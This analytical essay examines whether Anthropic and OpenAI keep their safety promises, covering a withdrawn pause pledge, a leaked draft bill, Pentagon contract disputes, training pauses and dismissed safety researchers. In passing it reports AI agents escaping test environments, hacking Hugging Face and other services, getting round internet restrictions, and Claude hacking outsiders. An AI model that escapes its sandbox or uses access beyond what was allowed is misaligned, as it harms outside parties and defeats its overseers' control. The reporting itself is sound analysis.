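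LaRossa also said that OpenAI was working to have Anthropic's designation removed. That is some evidence against the claim that Altman wanted to help the government punish Anthropic, though OpenAI may have feared the same treatment. Amodei had also criticised an automated filter offered by the defence contractor Palantir as a way to placate staff, but this example was less relevant than it looked, because a person who knew OpenAI's plans told The Information that OpenAI wasn't working with Palantir on its Pentagon business.

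Records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit in September 2026 bear on his technical argument. They show that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A safeguard that depends on the model refusing does little if the customer has asked for one that seldom refuses. OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it signed (Direct Message News, 2026, *The Pentagon asked OpenAI for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract*), so the request is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but not of what OpenAI agreed to. The documents also covered Anthropic, which *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) counted among four companies with an intimate relationship to the military.

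The evidence only partly supports Amodei's account of the government's motives. A few hours before Amodei wrote the memo, Trump called the company's people "leftwing nut jobs" in the post that ordered agencies to stop using its products. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the talks, said a week later that he didn't trust the outputs of a model whose makers were "so wedded to their own policy preferences". These remarks suggest that politics mattered, but they don't show that a donation would have changed the outcome. Michael could have had the same worry about the loyalties of a supplier that had donated.

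### Whether fear of leaks makes insiders write less

Albergotti thought that a memo from the head of such a large company "would no doubt leak". The Washington Times (2026), citing the New York Post, quotes an anonymous Anthropic shareholder who complained that a normal chief executive would have known he was "risking a lot by saying this all in writing". The shareholder was objecting to the written record, whether or not they shared the opinions in it. If executives respond by putting less in writing, outsiders will learn less from future leaks.

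Economists have studied a similar change at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its interest rate committee, the FOMC, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Most members didn't know that the staff also kept typed transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that the transcripts existed and agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Members had long thought they were speaking privately, but now they knew that the public would eventually read what they said.

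Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used transcripts from 1989 to 1997 to compare whether members spoke against the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan, before and after the change in 1993. Voting members became less likely to voice disagreement after the change. They had already been reluctant to disagree on the public record. An earlier study of the same years, Meade (2005), found disagreement in roughly 30% of members' spoken positions but in only 7.5% of their official votes, so an outsider who saw only the votes would have missed about three-quarters of the disagreement.

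Comparing two periods can mislead, because monetary policy also changed in other ways in the early 1990s. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) addressed this by comparing new members with experienced ones. New members have more of a reputation to make, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy should affect both groups. The study used software to sort the language of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006, into 40 topics, then measured which members discussed which topics.

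Publication had two effects on the newcomers, relative to the veterans. They prepared better for the discussion of the economy, covering more topics and citing more figures. They also took less part in the debate over interest rates, and Hansen and colleagues interpret this as conformity. The study also estimated how far each member's topics spread to later speakers, and by that measure the newcomers became more influential. On balance, the gain from preparation seemed to outweigh the loss from conformity.

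An AI company differs from the Fed in ways that probably make the loss larger. Fed members' words stayed private for five years, and Amodei's for five days. A leaker can release the worst page alone, whereas the Fed publishes whole meetings, so readers see a careless remark in context. Amodei's readers could also take away contracts, while a Fed member risked embarrassment. And an executive can telephone instead of writing, or say nothing, but Fed members have to meet and discuss interest rates. However, publication at the Fed was certain, while Anthropic's staff had seen only two leaks in several years, and people may not change their habits much for a small risk.

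Companies may also gain from preparation. An executive who expects a memo to leak has a reason to check its facts, leave out insults, and perhaps avoid making private plans that contradict public promises. Avoiding such plans would benefit the public. But leaders who intend to break a promise can protect themselves more easily by not writing their plans down.

The change affects how much outsiders can learn from finding no damning memo. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the probability that such a memo exists is 0.6 at an insincere company and 0.2 at a sincere one. If a thorough search finds nothing, a reader's belief that the company is sincere should rise from 50% to 67%. If fear of leaks makes everyone careful and the probabilities drop to 0.15 and 0.1, the same search result should raise that belief from 50% to only 51%.

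Junior staff may change their habits more than their bosses do, as the Fed's newcomers did. The lost records would then include objections from people who tried to get a promise kept. Antigone Davis put her warning at Meta in writing, but a more cautious employee might have only said it aloud.

Amodei can't easily stop talking to his staff. He told Bloomberg in June that he spent probably half his time talking to the company about its culture, because new hires from large technology firms would otherwise "recapitulate the only thing they know". But he could do more of this aloud and less on Slack, which would leave outsiders fewer private statements to compare with his public ones.

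## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its draft federal law

On 24 February 2026, three days before Amodei wrote his memo about OpenAI and the Pentagon, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise. Since 2023 it had said it would stop making its models more powerful if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic announced the change itself, but outsiders still had to work out whether the company had ever meant to keep the promise.

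### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted that September. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs, which required stricter security and testing for more dangerous models. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet the requirements of the level it was about to reach.

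Anthropic planned to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning some margin before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would halt training, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause.

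The company also wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." It said it might loosen the rules in an emergency, such as a rogue state coming close to causing a global catastrophe, but that it would then consult governments and make its case in public as far as it could.

Anthropic's submission to the British government, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research centre GovAI also reads the first policy as a commitment to pause.

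Changing the policy was a much easier way to avoid the pledge than invoking the emergency clause. The board could change any part of the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors. The company only had to publish the new text before acting on it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures the company would take by itself from those it recommends for the whole industry. The industry-wide measures are more ambitious, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

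Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies hadn't shown that the risk was high. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some of the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had said that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

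Anthropic also argued that if careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported. That may be true, but the company already knew about reckless competitors in 2023 and allowed for them only in an emergency. The main change since then was in its hope that governments would step in.

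The new policy still includes a limited promise to delay. If Anthropic has an extremely capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also wait if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. A critic writing as CA23 (2026) estimated in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic's lead would be less than a month. If so, the first promise could delay a dangerous model by a few weeks at most.

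Anthropic has now published its condition about competitors, so the new promise doesn't mislead anyone by hiding it. It is harder to tell whether the company's leaders already had the condition in mind while the old promise was in force.

### What an insider said about the old promise

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. On the day of the change, he gave his personal view in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of these policies. He didn't think unilateral commitments had ever been a good idea. He wished the first version had not given such a strong impression of being one, and he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

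Karnofsky also thought the change was urgent. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required safeguards ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be much the same. He thought slowing down that much would be a bad idea for Anthropic.

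So the company dropped the promise at about the time it began to expect to have to keep it. That is strong evidence that the pledge was no longer sincere by 2026. It is weaker evidence about 2023, because Karnofsky didn't work at Anthropic then, and the board and Amodei may have meant the promise before they knew how hard the higher levels would be.

Karnofsky was writing for the public, so he had a reason to make the change look sensible. One commenter pointed out that he also stood to become very rich through his marriage when Anthropic sold shares. But he could have defended the new policy without conceding that the company had misled people about the old one.

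Several readers were angry. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. They had said he should hold Anthropic to it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in these complaints, but that he had seen surprisingly few details of who had promised what to whom.

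If the first reader's account is right, those employees either believed the pledge was binding or wanted him to believe it was. It seems more likely that most of them believed it, since ordinary staff had little to gain by deceiving an acquaintance. But they didn't control the policy. Employees can be sincere about a promise that their leaders regard as provisional, and their sincerity makes the promise more convincing to outsiders.

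Two facts count in Anthropic's favour. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards for its third level even though it wasn't sure its model needed them. It also could have kept the pledge in name by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said it rejected this because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would have found that option attractive, since far fewer people would have noticed. Critics reply that Anthropic had already quietly weakened earlier versions of the policy, for example by removing the promise to plan its finances for a pause.

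### Why the power to rewrite a promise weakens it

A promise constrains a company only if getting out of it would have serious consequences. If the company can amend the promise, the penalty for breaking it may never matter.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would lose Anthropic 30 in profit and openly breaking the pledge would lose it 50 in trust. If those were the only choices, even an insincere company would pause. But if the company can also amend the pledge, and doing so loses it only 10 in trust, it will amend. The effective penalty is then 10 rather than 50, and the pledge can hold the company only to actions that would lose it less than 10.

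Amending the pledge early reduces the penalty further. If Anthropic had dropped the pledge just after one of its models failed its tests, journalists would have had a dangerous model to write about. Anthropic acted when, by its own account, the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so the public saw a change in a document. It also didn't need the emergency clause, which required it to consult governments, because the board could amend the policy for any reason.

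One LessWrong commenter argued that nobody has committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another replied that the text had been very clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that the chance of the text changing was a separate matter. The second commenter is right about the wording, and its clarity has some value because outsiders could see exactly what the company gave up in 2026. But someone deciding in 2023 whether to work for Anthropic needed to know what it would do in 2026, and couldn't learn that from the wording.

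Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after the rewrite. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes so quickly. It also means outsiders should treat each version mainly as a description of current plans.

Anthropic could have made the pledge harder to change by giving the Trust a veto, where the policy required only consultation, or by promising a year's notice before any weakening took effect. Laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, make it more expensive to break a framework but do little to stop a company from adopting a weaker one.

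Even a weakly binding pledge can change what a company does. Karnofsky credits the old policy with Anthropic's defences against "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model to give answers its makers have tried to block. Many departments with other priorities had to help build those defences, and the policy gave them all the same target. He thinks pledges work best when they are ambitious but achievable. That may be good management, but it also means a company would promise only what it already expected to do.

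### What Anthropic told its early backers

People had argued before about an Anthropic promise, one that was never written down. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei believing that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI. The writer Gwern Branwen has said he got a similar impression from a discussion with Amodei in October 2022. As he understood it, Anthropic would build models as good as any in the world to study them, but would release only the second-best.

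Anthropic's pitch to other investors sounded very different. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that the company's fundraising documents described a future model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day. In them, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Branwen's account, Anthropic always meant to *train* models at the frontier, and the pitch was about training. But investors would expect a return on billions of dollars, and it's hard to see how a company could provide one for long by selling only the second-best product. Someone who heard both accounts would have had good reason to ask which one Anthropic would follow when it could not follow both. Anthropic settled that question in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance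 on every rival.

The evidence that Amodei made a promise is thin. Neither Moskovitz nor Branwen has produced a written record, and Branwen spoke up only after Moskovitz's remark had become public, so their accounts aren't fully independent. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategic priority but never a commitment. Amodei might also have changed his mind after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started the race he had wanted to avoid.

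Still, two well-informed people who wanted Anthropic to be cautious came away thinking it would be, and he seems not to have told them when the plan changed. The two-audience model predicts this pattern. Donors worried about AI wanted to hear about restraint and investors about winning, and in private a company can tell each group what it wants to hear.

### What the draft law would have done

By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was arguing that governments had to slow AI down because companies couldn't do it alone. He published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Three people who knew about the effort had told Politico about it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

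Stanciuc (2026) summarised the draft law's main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and the Chinese journalist 陈 (2026) added some details in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*. The table lists these terms beside positions Anthropic had taken in public.

| Subject | The leaked draft | Anthropic's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that there is a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Developers of the most capable models should have to make a strong argument that they are safe |
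| Which risks count | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control | The same three, plus AI that automates AI research |
| Who evaluates | Evaluators who register with Commerce; the AI company may pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result | Anthropic's own outside reviewers should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue |
| Reporting | Evaluators tell Commerce of an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment; companies report serious incidents within 15 days | Companies should disclose their tests and report incidents |
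| State laws | Overrides state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not on child safety or civil rights | Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong national standard |

The biggest difference is in the first row. In its own policy, Anthropic recommended that the developer have to show that a model is safe, whereas under the draft the government would have to show that the model poses an imminent danger. 陈 noted that no publicly known AI accident had reached the draft's threshold. The draft also barred all other agencies and officials from suspending a model on their own authority.

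Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson said the bill represented proposals the company had advocated since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

### How critics and Anthropic argued about it

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's version was much weaker and arguably made a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objected that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and said they would compete for AI companies' business by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.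 Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) printed much of Cimino's statement, with his own responses, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the draft put Anthropic's published ideas into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws. He also said that the $1 billion and 50-person thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to revisit them.

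Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how officials can act on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace law is faster than this comparison suggests, because officials can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He thought the government should be able to take down a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, since some mistakes with AI may be impossible to undo. He also pointed out that the government's only source of information inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen.

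Anthropic had a recent reason to want a court involved. In June the government had imposed export controls on two of its models, a step Mowshowitz himself called terribly ad hoc. A company that cared deeply about safety could still fear that a hostile administration would switch off its products. But a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would have asked for the same clause, so the clause doesn't help show which kind of company Anthropic is.

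Cimino's account of the politics is more helpful to Anthropic. He said some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that doesn't constrain regulation at the state or federal level, so a bill that left every state law in place might have been harder to pass. Mowshowitz thought this made the draft worse, because an opening offer tends to anchor what follows. Someone who wants strong rules would normally start with a strong bill and let others weaken it, but Mowshowitz didn't think, on balance, that Anthropic's draft was clearly better than passing nothing.

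### What Amodei said in December

Cimino's reply didn't satisfy Calvin, and Amodei answered him on 21 October, conceding that the company could have handled the draft better. Amodei said much more on 7 December, after Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders were good at saying sensible things about AI laws but that people now had to judge them by their actions. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认"幕后推动"AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives a long account of the December statement.

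Amodei called the text an attempt, at the request of some congressional offices, to turn Anthropic's framework into legislative language. He said it was not even a first draft of a bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes by his team, which had made the text look like a complete law and had written the override of state laws too broadly. He also said he hadn't read the text himself, because it was not a serious effort to get a law passed. EconoTimes' shorter report, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), agrees on these points.

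This retraction was more informative than his apology in March because he named a specific clause and said what was wrong with it. But Cimino had already promised to rewrite that clause in October, so the new information was that Amodei hadn't read the draft.

He is probably telling the truth about that, since the admission made him look careless and people on social media immediately mocked him for it. He contrasted the draft with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He said that for that bill he had drafted possible alternatives himself, written most of the company's letter to legislators and called the governor. He has also said that if the federal text had been a real attempt at a law, he would have read every word twice.

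If Anthropic's chief executive hadn't read the draft, it is poor evidence of his own intentions. It is better evidence of how the company behaves when he isn't paying attention. Anthropic gave Congress a complete text on a subject he calls urgent, and he left that text to others. His description of it as not even a first draft is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's in October, who told the press that it contained "sensible policies" for Congress to act on.

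He said that Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and had played a key role in passing Illinois's law, the strongest in the country. The draft federal law would have overridden state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, which are the core of such laws. It would be odd for Anthropic to put so much effort into laws it secretly planned to cancel, so the breadth of the override may well have been a drafting mistake. Alternatively, Anthropic may have seen the state laws partly as a way to push Congress towards a single national standard.

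Amodei did not change his position on the courts. He argued that a law letting officials block any model they chose might be looser in practice, because they would never have to justify their decisions, while officials who must go to court tend to apply stricter standards. But under the draft, officials would have had to go to court only when they wanted to block a model, so they would not have had to justify allowing one.

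By then he had also called for much stronger laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposed requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of the frontier. He may have held these views all along, as his September essay suggests. But he published the list after a month of criticism, when a company embarrassed by its own draft would have wanted to say something stronger. The next text Anthropic gives Congress will be better evidence, because Amodei has said he will now lobby in person, so he can't say again that he hasn't read it.

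Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different doubt about these calls. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked for a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to help whoever is in front. The rule may still be a good one, but Anthropic's support for it is weaker evidence of sincerity than the same support from a company in fourth place.

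### Nine decisions that Amodei called costly

Amodei's reply to Calvin in October also listed nine things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year at a commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) both describe the list. A decision is good evidence of sincerity only if it meets the separating condition, so the table includes an assessment of whether an insincere company would have made the same decision.

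| Decision | What outsiders could see of the cost | Would an insincere company do it? | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos-class models | The dates, but not the lost sales | Possibly | Shortage of chips; fear of blame for hacking |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | A lost contract and a public blacklisting | Probably not | Approval from staff and users |
| Not selling to Chinese-controlled firms | Mostly Amodei's own estimate | Possibly | Favour in Washington; keeping rivals from copying its models |
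| Strict filters on biology | Complaints from users, rivals' sales pitches | Yes, but looser ones | Fear of lawsuits |
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Little, since the risk was political | Possibly | Influence over rules it would have to follow anyway |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Little | Probably | Slowing down Chinese competitors |
| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Almost nothing | Yes | Publicity |
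| Long risk reports and system cards | Staff time, material for critics | Yes, in some form | Legal duties to disclose |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The size of the gift | Possibly | Goodwill before selling shares |

Amodei cited the Mythos delay as an example of a large sacrifice. Anthropic first had these models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

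Anthropic probably sacrificed less than the four-month delay suggests. Any company needs some weeks to test and prepare a new model, so part of the time between February and the limited release in April would have passed anyway. Outsiders couldn't see that part of the delay until Amodei described it. Anthropic was also short of computing power in the spring, so it may not have been able to serve many more customers.

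But the lead was worth something. By October, Anthropic said, a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic would have had little competition during some of the months it held Mythos back. *Dario's weird race to the top* (2026) compares this with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous. That decision looked like it was for show because OpenAI had nothing at stake, whereas Anthropic gave up at least part of a valuable lead. An insincere company with plenty of chips would probably have released the model sooner, though perhaps not at once, since a wave of hacking traced to its product could have ruined the company.

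The refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence on the list. Anyone could see what Anthropic stood to lose, and the company knew it was risking punishment because the Pentagon had announced its deadline in advance. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" the same day, which provides a rough comparison. Many new users came to Claude afterwards, but Anthropic could hardly have counted on that, and its business customers had reason to be frightened away. The decision came three days after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Within a week, the company had kept one expensive promise, which restricted what one customer could do, and given up another, which might have stopped its research for years.

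Amodei has said that cutting off Chinese-controlled companies cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, a significant share of its revenue at the time. If the figure is right, few companies indifferent to the issue would have given up so much, but outsiders have mostly had to take his word for it. The decision also pleased American officials and made it harder for Chinese laboratories to learn from Claude. Anthropic had a safety motive for hindering those laboratories, which it thinks are less careful, as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't tell from the decision how much each motive mattered.

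The biology filters are less dramatic evidence, but fairly convincing. Amodei said they are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Other companies have similar filters, so having them proves little. The extra strictness of Anthropic's filters is more useful evidence, because a company that only feared lawsuits could have copied its rivals and kept the biologists as customers. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy behind the filters, was unsure they had been worth the effort.

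Supporting laws and publishing essays are weaker evidence of a company's sincerity, because an insincere company could more easily do the same. Amodei said that backing SB 53 was politically dangerous when AI regulation was unpopular, and that Anthropic had wanted a stronger version than the one that passed. The danger may have been real, but outsiders can't measure it. Anthropic's support for export controls is a little more informative now that, according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has stopped supporting them. It would be more informative still if the controls hurt Anthropic more than its Chinese competitors.

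### How much the list proves

Amodei acknowledged that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision. He argued from the record as a whole, and the argument has some merit, because it would take many coincidences for nine sacrifices all to serve a company's own interests. If a sincere company would make each of these choices with probability 0.9 and an insincere one with probability 0.6, nine independent choices would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5^9 ≈ 38. That would raise a reader's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to 97%.

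That calculation is wrong because Amodei picked the nine decisions himself. If an insincere company faced thirty such decisions in a year and had a 60% chance of taking the safer course in each, it would make about eighteen safe choices on average, and it would have at least nine to list more than 99.9% of the time. A long list is therefore almost no evidence of sincerity. The one or two decisions that an insincere company would have been least likely to make are better evidence.

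Calvin's list has the same weakness, since he chose his nine items to show the opposite. They included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the withdrawal of the pledge to pause, the draft law, and a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic had blamed the incidents on a "misconfiguration" rather than the model's goals, but later backed away from that explanation.

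Amodei answered that the spending was ordinary business and predated his call for a slowdown. He agreed that the company could have handled the letter and the draft law better, and defended the change to the pledge by saying Anthropic needed flexibility. Mowshowitz accepted that many of Amodei's nine decisions had required substantial sacrifices, and did not think any of them was a scheme. But he said that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to decide as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. That would make those decisions weaker evidence than they look, even if Amodei described them honestly.

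In his November essay, Amodei cited the list to support his claim that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. He also wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic had named the tests that would make it pause in 2023, but Amodei named none for this promise, so nobody outside the company could tell when it would have to stop.

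## OpenAI's dismissed safety researchers and the warnings of unnamed staff

Unlike Amodei, OpenAI had named a condition under which it would pause, and in August 2026 one of its models seemed to meet it. That summer and autumn OpenAI twice halted some of its training, tightened its safety rules and called for limits on the whole industry. It also dismissed three safety researchers, who said they had only been doing their jobs.

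### Two pauses and what they cost

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pause development once a model posed a "Critical" hacking risk. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached that level. In July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services.

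On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The pause applied to the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller runs and product work continued.

OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays", but it did not say how much the pause cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate does not cover the pause. OpenAI did publish an estimate that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that customers would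 not pay for this. An ongoing cost is better evidence of commitment to safety than a short pause, although OpenAI could quietly reduce it later.

So OpenAI at least partly kept an inconvenient promise, and did so while its main competitor carried on. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the hack had frightened legislators and customers, so OpenAI had much to gain from appearing cautious, and even a company indifferent to safety would want to avoid a second hack. The delay was also short. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August and had released Astra itself by early September, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026).

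The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", but again gave no figure. Eleven days is a substantial loss if the leading companies are only weeks apart. However, reporters were uncovering further break-ins by OpenAI's agents that same month, so the company again had a lot to gain from looking careful.

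### New rules and a proposed limit

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hoped these documents would eventually become "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but called that an "aspirational north star". Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, described more definite measures. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and requires a review before staff or customers can use a model. An outsider with enough access could catch OpenAI breaking these rules, so they are more informative than an aspiration.

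On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI much better. The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower figure means a more capable model. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity and makes a simple comparison unfair. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought the limit would help but companies could game it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warned that a cap on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous,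 according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

The proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to stop if others refuse, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it. But Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity figures, which he acknowledged gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting "a real cost to itself". OpenAI can't take that information back, so publishing it was a sunk cost signal and more persuasive than the proposal it accompanied.

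### Why OpenAI dismissed three researchers

News of the dismissals broke on 1 October, the day the second pause ended. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable by humans.

The Wall Street Journal's sources alleged that the three researchers had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described a narrower suspicion, that they had leaked model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The researchers deny wrongdoing.

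OpenAI's statements were vaguer. On 9 October it said that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. But Balesni wrote on X that he thought OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

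The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had published their side the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table shows their answers beside the accusations, some of which they heard only as rumours.

| Accusation or rumour | The researchers' answer | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | His messages and the policy in force when he sent them |
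| Balesni talked too much to outside safety groups | Directors and senior executives knew about his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything | The material he shared and his managers' replies |
| Wang read an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, opened one message by accident and reported it within minutes | IT requests and access logs |
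| They told The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor | They were not the source, and the article damaged their own work | The identity of the source |
| They shared a memo meant for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them | The memo, which nobody has publicly identified |

OpenAI has not released the policy it calls clear or the findings of its investigation, and the letter quotes no messages or approvals. Both sides may have legal reasons for withholding these records, but OpenAI could publish a general rule on talking to outside evaluators without disclosing anyone's personnel file.

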